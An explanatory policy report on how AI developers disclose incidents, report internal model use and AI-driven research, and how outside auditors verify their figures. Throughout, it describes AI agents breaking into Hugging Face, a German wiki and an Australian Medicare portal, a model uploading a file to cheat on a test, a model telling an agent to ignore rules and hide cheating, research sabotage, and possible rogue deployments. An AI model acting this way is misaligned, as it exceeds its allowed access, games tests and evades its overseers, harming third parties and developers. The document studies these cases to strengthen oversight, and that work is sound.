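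Outsiders can sometimes measure the full extent of an incident themselves. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 of the agents' posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

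But the victim has to know to look. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. An outside record makes an incident hard to deny, but somebody has to raise the incident first.

Purely internal incidents leave no such record. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model in training produced instructions for an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. The case affected nobody outside the company, and OpenAI could have omitted it without outsiders noticing. An auditor with access could read the transcripts of the cases the company had found, but would struggle to determine how many it had missed.

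A reporting form should count incidents involving outside organisations separately from internal incidents. The regulator can contact a sample of those organisations and compare their logs with the developer's account. For internal incidents, it has to rely on the coverage and catch rate of the developer's monitoring, and on whoever verified those figures.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

The dates of the known cases show how companies report when the law sets no effective deadline.

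| Case | When it happened | First public account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May 2026 | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
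| OpenAI model uploads a file to cheat on a test | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |

The public heard soonest about the attack on Hugging Face, which the company noticed and announced itself. Hugging Face did not name OpenAI, which identified the agents as its own five days later. The longest delay before disclosure, about 11 months, was in a case with no victim. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says the model put a file on a public hosting service so that it could cite the file in its answer. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they include only those that eventually became public.

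Companies other than OpenAI have also been slow to report incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions Anthropic's disclosure in July, and Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests involved dated back to April. According to The Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

The Medicare case has the most complete timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay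 was 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, can shorten only the 29 days after discovery. Shortening the 54 days before it requires a duty to monitor. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover a case like Medicare, but probably not the wiki or anything that stayed inside the company.

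OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Agency staff then didn't see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, because it had gone to a public inbox that they checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

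OpenAI's new framework only partly fixes this. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones. Cases that affect third parties go on this slow track, which would explain why the Medicare breach was missing from the reports OpenAI published six days after its email. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says the Hugging Face attack would have gone there too. The most serious cases therefore have no deadline. Delaying publication is reasonable because a report could show others how to get in before the victim has fixed the problem. For the same reason, the victim should be told immediately, and Kwon said OpenAI would now do so.

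OpenAI gave two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could therefore report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

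### What California asks about internal use

All five cases involved models that companies were training or testing, and none involved customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible for the July attack. A law that applies at release would not have covered it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models (quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

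The duty applies to assessments, but the statute says little about what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty, without minimum requirements, gives companies a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all. A company that skipped assessments would struggle to explain why, since it must also publish a safety framework that describes how it handles the risks of internal use. But it could meet both duties with a fairly superficial assessment.

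Few people see the summaries of internal-use assessments. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The statute lets the emergency office share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, does not mention the summaries.

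Developers have a separate duty to report incidents, but the threshold is high. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face attack met every part of that definition. On 10 August, an official from the emergency office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

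The definition depends on conclusions that a regulator could usually reach only after reading a report. For instance, it may take weeks to establish whether an agent deceived its developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident without any need to establish the agents' intentions. It would also cover many trivial cases, so it works best if developers first file a short notice and submit a fuller report only when the regulator asks for one.

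### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. They include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Their list has 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, of which they would give priority to four:

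- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the details. Charnock and colleagues prefer a fixed schedule to reports tied to releases.

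The four priorities would give an overseer more information than California's summaries necessarily do, and a developer could respond to them without revealing much of commercial value. But they mostly cover plans, and none covers what has gone wrong, although Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that disclosing recent incidents would help. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were running at once, but ranked that lower. A regulator who adopts the list should add both incidents and deployment volume, because some measure of volume is needed to interpret an incident count.

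### Do developers have a reason to mislead?

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify. But they think developers face "only weak incentives to mislead", because the frameworks and reports form a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves false.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with its release of a new coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. The group could make such a specific accusation, whether or not it was right, because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing.

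The main complaint about the incidents of 2026, however, is that companies kept quiet for too long, and outsiders can't learn about an incident from written records if nobody writes one for them. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It may well have believed this, but the German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk could also defend each of their judgements individually.

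Developers also have substantial incentives to leave things out of their reports. OpenAI's admissions led to a government task force and a parliamentary inquiry in Australia, and on 16 November California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, blaming its lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). An incident that nobody discovers has no such consequences for the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards, and that pressure to publish could discourage them from examining their own practices too closely.

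The paper predates the summer's incidents. OpenAI did eventually email Services Australia about a breach that the agency might never have found, which a company determined to hide its failures would not have done. The evidence suggests that developers have little reason to invent a false account, but considerably more reason to delay reporting an incident or to decide that a borderline case doesn't count as one.

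A reporting duty could require developers to keep a written record of those decisions too. The developer would list every suspected incident that its staff or monitors raised, with the date, the decision whether to report it and the reason. An auditor could then read the entries the developer had decided not to report, and would have seen the wiki on the list months before the researchers found it.

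## Reporting how much AI research is done by AI

Overseers also want to know how much of a developer's research is done by AI, because AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress a lot. The speedup would begin inside the companies, where few outsiders could see it.

### Why the figure could give early warning

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates how fast progress could become if AI did all the research. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

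Their estimate depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, but improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A number called r measures the balance between these effects. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Earlier research on three fields of AI gave central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, although in two of the fields the plausible range extended below 1.

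With average values from those fields, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The last four would take just over three months, so a regulator that received quarterly reports could miss a sixteenfold improvement between reports.

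This calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of chips or data, and no company meets these conditions yet. A measure of automation would show how close companies are to full automation. Spending figures would also help researchers estimate r, if companies broke them down into staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

Better data may not settle the argument, though. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, partly because they had different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit overall progress can see the automated share of research rise to 90% without changing their mind.

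Outsiders can see very little of this for themselves. They can estimate a company's research staff from LinkedIn and its compute from its spending. They can also test released models, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. They may not even agree on whether progress is accelerating. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had begun a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

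### Fourteen possible measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures and rated how feasible and how sensitive each would be.

| Kind | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
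| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
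| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
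| Organisation | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Test scores can give early warning, because a model has an ability before a company relies on it. But they share the weaknesses of other benchmarks, and a good score doesn't mean a model is useful at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None of them, including the two that led its capability index, met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

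The measures of actual use are more realistic but are available later. Some are also ambiguous. A company might lay off researchers because AI has replaced them or because it is short of money. It might also hire more people as automation advances, since people become more valuable while some essential task still needs them. Surveys are easy to run, but staff can misjudge how much AI helps them, and Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

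Chan and colleagues therefore want overseers to read the measures together. If AI takes part in more of a company's important decisions while its work also contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

### Four measures for confidential reports

Chan and colleagues suggest four of the 14 for confidential reporting to governments: AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending. They add that the reports could give industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets, but they could hide a company where AI does much more of the research than it does elsewhere. If AI does 10% of the research at four companies of equal size and 60% at a fifth, the average is 20%.

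High-stakes decisions include whether to start a large training run, how to divide compute among teams and whether to release a model. The people who approve such a decision would fill in a short survey as part of the normal sign-off. It would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. It would also ask how crucial AI's part was and how people oversaw it. Researchers may want to play down AI's role to protect their reputations, but an auditor could check their answers about what AI did against drafts and logs. This makes those answers more useful than the one about how crucial AI was.

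A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system, successful or not, to undermine the company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. For each one, the company would record the task, the model, how much freedom the model had, how staff noticed, how serious the incident was, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. That last judgement is difficult because a model's explanation of its behaviour can be misleading.

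This count, like any count of incidents, is hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many incidents its monitors miss. The company could estimate that number by staging sabotage in a copy of its research systems, as listed in the table.

The distribution of a company's compute is useful mainly because it shows internal inference, the compute that the company's own coding and research agents use. If internal inference grows faster than the compute that serves customers, the company is probably automating more of its research. If both grow at a similar rate, the company could just be getting bigger. Greater efficiency can hide an increase in automation. If agents do twice as much research with a model that needs half as much compute per task, internal inference stays the same.

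### Compute as a share of research spending

The last of the four measures is what economists call the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

One measure is how much companies spend on chips relative to salaries, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly feasible because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes.

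A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If the price of compute falls by a quarter and nothing else changes, its compute spending falls to $6 billion and its capital share to 75%. A regulator might conclude that the company had automated less of its research, even though the same people and chips were doing the same work.

The error can also go the other way. If the company spends another $4 billion on a larger training run, its share rises from 80% to about 86% without any more automation. If it instead replaced half of its staff with AI, cutting other costs from $2 billion to $1 billion, and its existing chips could do the extra work, the share would rise to 89%. The regulator couldn't tell from the percentages alone which increase came from automation.

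Companies should therefore report chip-hours and staff numbers alongside the capital share, and separate the cost of training from the cost of internal inference. Chip-hours would reveal the price change, and the cost breakdown would distinguish a large training run from greater use of AI researchers. The regulator also has to define "other costs". If the $2 billion left out another $2 billion that the company paid its researchers in stock, the true capital share would be 67%.

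Toner and colleagues seem less enthusiastic about this measure. They list the distribution of research spending as an indicator, but do not mark it as especially valuable or easy to collect. Many things other than automation can change the capital share, so I doubt a regulator would learn much from it on its own.

### What developers say about their own automation

Developers already publish some figures, which differ mostly because they count different things.

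| Company | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "Almost all" | Coding, technical design and research ideas in which staff use AI to some degree |
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Approved code that AI wrote |
| Google | 50%, early 2026 | New code that AI generated |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | AI research that Claude "led" |

Anthropic's 26% figure is the most ambitious of these figures because it covers research as a whole. In its September measurements, the company reported that the share was under 1% in February. Chan, Winter and colleagues date the rise from March, when they put the share at 1%. They describe the work as completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision.

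The figure therefore depends on how closely people supervise the work as well as on what Claude can do. Suppose a company has 100 equally large projects. Claude leads 10 of them, and does all the work on another 16 after a person approves its detailed plan. If the company drops the approval step, the share led by Claude rises from 10% to 26%, even though Claude is no more capable. The company could just as easily lower the figure by restoring the approval step as a formality.

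Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. This makes it practical to rate many tasks, but a new model may rate the same task differently from the old one. To show that the trend is real, the company could have the new model rate some of February's tasks again, and have people check a sample of the ratings.

OpenAI's main claim, made in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that by its own measurements it has built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Counting only tasks finished without help would therefore cut the number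 of successes in that range by more than half.

### From a share of the work to a change in pace

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity, because AI makes code easy to produce. Suppose a company's engineers write 100,000 lines a month, and AI adds 400,000, or 80% of the new total. If AI's lines are as useful as the engineers' lines, the company produces five times as much as before. If they are a fifth as useful, it produces 1.8 times as much, and if they are useless, it gains nothing. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive.

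Measuring the share of research done by AI has a related problem. One reader of Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does. Researchers might use AI to run hundreds of minor experiments they would previously have skipped, which would raise AI's share a lot but might hardly change the rate of progress.

Even a perfect measure of the share would need careful reading. Suppose AI does a share s of the researchers' original work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The research then becomes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. At 26%, that is 1.35 times. Going from 10% to 15% makes the research about 6% faster, but going from 90% to 95% makes it twice as fast. Chan and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which automating the last bottleneck greatly speeds up progress but barely changes the measures.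 (In practice AI's work takes time, experiments have to wait for chips, and AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the formula is only an illustration.)

Anthropic has also estimated the effect on its pace directly, and found that Mythos had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was the fourfold one in the title. The writer doubted that staff had really become four times as productive, but also thought Anthropic's estimate of the required gain was far too high. He guessed that progress would double if staff worked five times as fast, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply that they would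 need to work about eight times as fast.

If the fourfold gain was real, Anthropic was therefore far from doubling its pace of progress by its own estimate, but close to it by the post's. By November, METR's best estimate was that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. A regulator that asks for an estimate of acceleration should also ask for the productivity figure behind it and how the developer converted that figure into the estimate.

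### Proposals for a reporting duty

Several groups have proposed that developers report on automation, but they disagree about whether the law should require it and who should see the reports.

| Proposal | Main content | Main recipients | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET workshop | Capability tests, internal AI use, research spending and hiring | Government or public, possibly with more detail for government | Left open |
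| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Compute for autonomous research, human review | Government, in confidence | Yes |
| IFP | Five categories, from the science of AI to companies' risk management | Mostly the public | Only for risk management, incidents and rules for model behaviour |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Signs of an approaching acceleration, and loss-of-control risks | Governments and outside auditors | Policymakers should consider it |

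The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), which the advocacy group released on 10 August. It would apply to companies that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, plus an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change in automation. The group borrowed this arrangement from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. The extra report matters most if progress accelerates, because a quarterly report could then come too late.

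Companies would have to report the share of compute they devote to autonomous work in each category of research. They could supplement this with their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time AI had replaced. This is sensible because an auditor can check compute against job logs but has no independent record of hours that people didn't work. The auditor would still need a definition of "autonomous", and a company could change its reported share by adding or removing human approval steps.

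The same reports would state what proportion of AI's autonomous work people review. If people review 200 of 1,000 pieces a week, the rate is 20%. If AI then produces 10,000 pieces a week and people still review 200, the rate falls to 2%, a useful warning that review hasn't kept pace. The rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review the work. Under the plan, the reports would therefore also cover whether reviewers have the time and information to judge the work, and whether they can intervene before others use it.

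In October, the same group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the proposal came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

IFP would rather have companies publish most of this information voluntarily. Its five categories are general capabilities and the science of AI, AI's ability to do AI research, each company's use of AI in research, risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how models should behave. It wants legal requirements only for the last two, along with protection for whistleblowers. It favors publication mainly because outside experts could then study the trends, and it considers the commercial risks manageable.

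Toner and colleagues report another argument against mandates. Some workshop participants who had worked in government said companies were willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty might put company lawyers in charge of what officials hear, and it could lock in measures that soon become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation would partly address the risk of outdated measures by putting only broad categories in the law and leaving the details to regulators.

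However, voluntary reporting is least reliable when the information matters most, because a company may publish its automation figures while they impress investors, then stop when they might lead to restrictions. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe current voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and find that existing laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. They propose that governments consider standardised reports on three subjects: what might hold back an acceleration, whether one has begun, and how companies oversee the AI systems that do their research. People at OpenAI and Anthropic put their names to this proposal.

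### Why companies might report too little

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much research they have automated because they fear government intervention. Companies can also have an incentive to overstate it. Toner and colleagues note that companies may select information that supports a story for investors. A company could tell investors that AI writes nearly all its code and tell a regulator that people still lead nearly all its research. Both statements could be true, so the regulator should require companies to explain any difference between their public and confidential figures.

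Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalizing companies for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This would remove one reason to understate automation. Companies would still have some incentive to do so, because a high figure could lead to stricter reporting or trigger safety measures in their own frameworks.

A regulator can rely less on the company's definitions by asking for examples of the work. Each quarter, the company could supply a random sample of finished research tasks, with a record of who chose, did and reviewed each one. The regulator would then apply its own definition of work that AI "led". If the true share was 26%, a sample of 50 tasks would usually give a result between 14% and 38%, while 300 tasks would usually give one between 21% and 31%. The larger sample would be enough to show that a reported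 figure of 10% was wrong, but not a reported figure of 22%.

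## Having internal figures checked by outsiders

In an earlier example, a company reported that its unreleased model scored 30% on a hacking test when it had scored 70%. How much access outsiders need to catch a false statement like this depends on what the company misstated.

| False statement | Least access likely to expose it | How the company could still hide the truth |
|---|---|---|
| "Our tests show the model is safe" (the tests were too easy) | The safety report and supporting documents | Describe the tests misleadingly |
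| "The model scored 30%" (it scored 70%) | The model, to rerun the test | Hand over a weaker model |
| "We ran the test once" (it ran it five times and reported the lowest score) | Test logs and staff interviews | Withhold some of the logs |
| "We have no stronger model" (it has one) | The whole company for months, including its compute records | Run the model on undeclared chips |

### Reading the documents

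Document review needs the least access, but it can still find serious problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how staff used the model. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even allowing for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

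An expert can find this kind of fault without access to the model. But if Anthropic had made up the survey responses, METR would probably have made the same criticisms without noticing.

### Rerunning the tests

Governments have had access to some unreleased models since 2024. In August of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, had already tested one of Anthropic's models before release and shared the results with the US institute.

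OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

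OpenAI chose which case to publicise, so it may not be typical. It is still a good reason to let outside testers design their own tests. If CAISI had only repeated OpenAI's tests, it would probably have confirmed the company's results and missed both flaws.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a pilot in February and March 2026 in which METR staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. An overseer could not have reached that conclusion from released models, and comparing four companies is easier when the same people have examined all of them. But no law required the companies to take part, and a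 company with something to hide could have declined.

### Reading logs and interviewing staff

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented attempt to check a developer's account against its own records. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The terms were narrow, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

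OpenAI had first offered two days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers found gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity, asked about them, and received a more complete set only on their third and last visit. Someone sent a single file by email might never have known anything was missing. Repeated visits help because auditors can compare the records with each other and with what staff tell them, then return with more questions.

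There was also too much material for the researchers to read themselves, so they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A legal right to read every log is therefore of little use to an auditor who has only a week to read them.

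### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Since then, Anthropic has largely kept the promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has begun a more limited programme.

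On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to bank supervisors' practice of keeping permanent inspectors in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Permanent inspectors can notice things that nobody thought to ask about, such as a safety rule that staff routinely ignore.

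METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could make it harder to check a compute count based on the model's size.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

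| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and OpenAI picks which staff it can talk to |
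| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety policies, and the assessors don't have access to Slack, where staff presumably have much of their everyday discussion. In many cases, OpenAI can also approve the members of the assessment team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans further embedded assessments. OpenAI is already discussing one with METR on monitoring and a longer one with Transluce.

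These assessments could expose the first two kinds of false statement in the table at the start of this section, and sometimes the third. Only METR's position at Anthropic gives an outsider much chance of learning about a model the company hasn't mentioned.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors should report how much they had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Several contributors work for organisations that conduct such assessments, so they know the practical problems but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

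| Level | Time | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | The auditors reproduced the company's test results, and the company followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
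| 3, high | Several years | The company has disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly send the model questions, read its answers and accept what the company tells them about everything else. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, including samples of logs and records of how the company divides its compute. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the model they tested and the one customers use, so the company should no longer be able to pass off a weaker model as the one customers get. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that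 what they examined is representative of the rest.

Level 3 auditors can examine any system or decision, read internal messages about safety and continuously monitor the company's compute use. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, hardware checks and several audit teams that work independently of each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, though heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

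Companies' worries about their secrets and the shortage of trained auditors are bigger obstacles to outside checks than cost. Cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars is only about what Anthropic spent on computing every few hours in the first half of 2026.

Outside checking can make a test score for a particular model about as dependable as a chip count, possibly more, because the auditor can repeat the measurement. Verifying that a company has left nothing out is much harder. Even level 3 auditors would rule out secret training runs by accounting for the company's compute, so the most thorough audit of internal metrics still depends on an observable input, the number of chips the company has.

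### How much access, data and compute

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model's internals, and companies usually resist. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps, compared with more data or compute. They simulated audits by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make, and the number of parameters it had. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next added the model's score for each possible answer, and further levels added its internal calculations layer by layer, from the output back towards the input.

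The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers used 1,650 small models and found that data and compute helped more than access did. This makes sense because the gap is an average. If an auditor simply compares yes-or-no answers from two groups, and each group's answers are split roughly evenly between yes and no, the typical error falls from about 50 percentage points with four queries in total to about 10 with 100.

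The second task was to catch a developer that substitutes answers. The probe had to tell whether a reported answer was the model's response to the given query or to a different one. Across 1,500 small models, access was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most, presumably because they still contain clear traces of the input and so reveal a mismatch between the query and the answer.

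The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the first of the hidden layers helped a lot, but access to more layers added little. More data and compute helped modestly. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, extra access did not always help, but extra compute still did.

Goyal and colleagues then looked for different combinations of resources that gave equally accurate results. Where these exist, a regulator can accept more of one resource in place of another. For example, a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could allow many more queries instead. Results from the second task suggest that this is a bad substitute if the auditor suspects manipulation.

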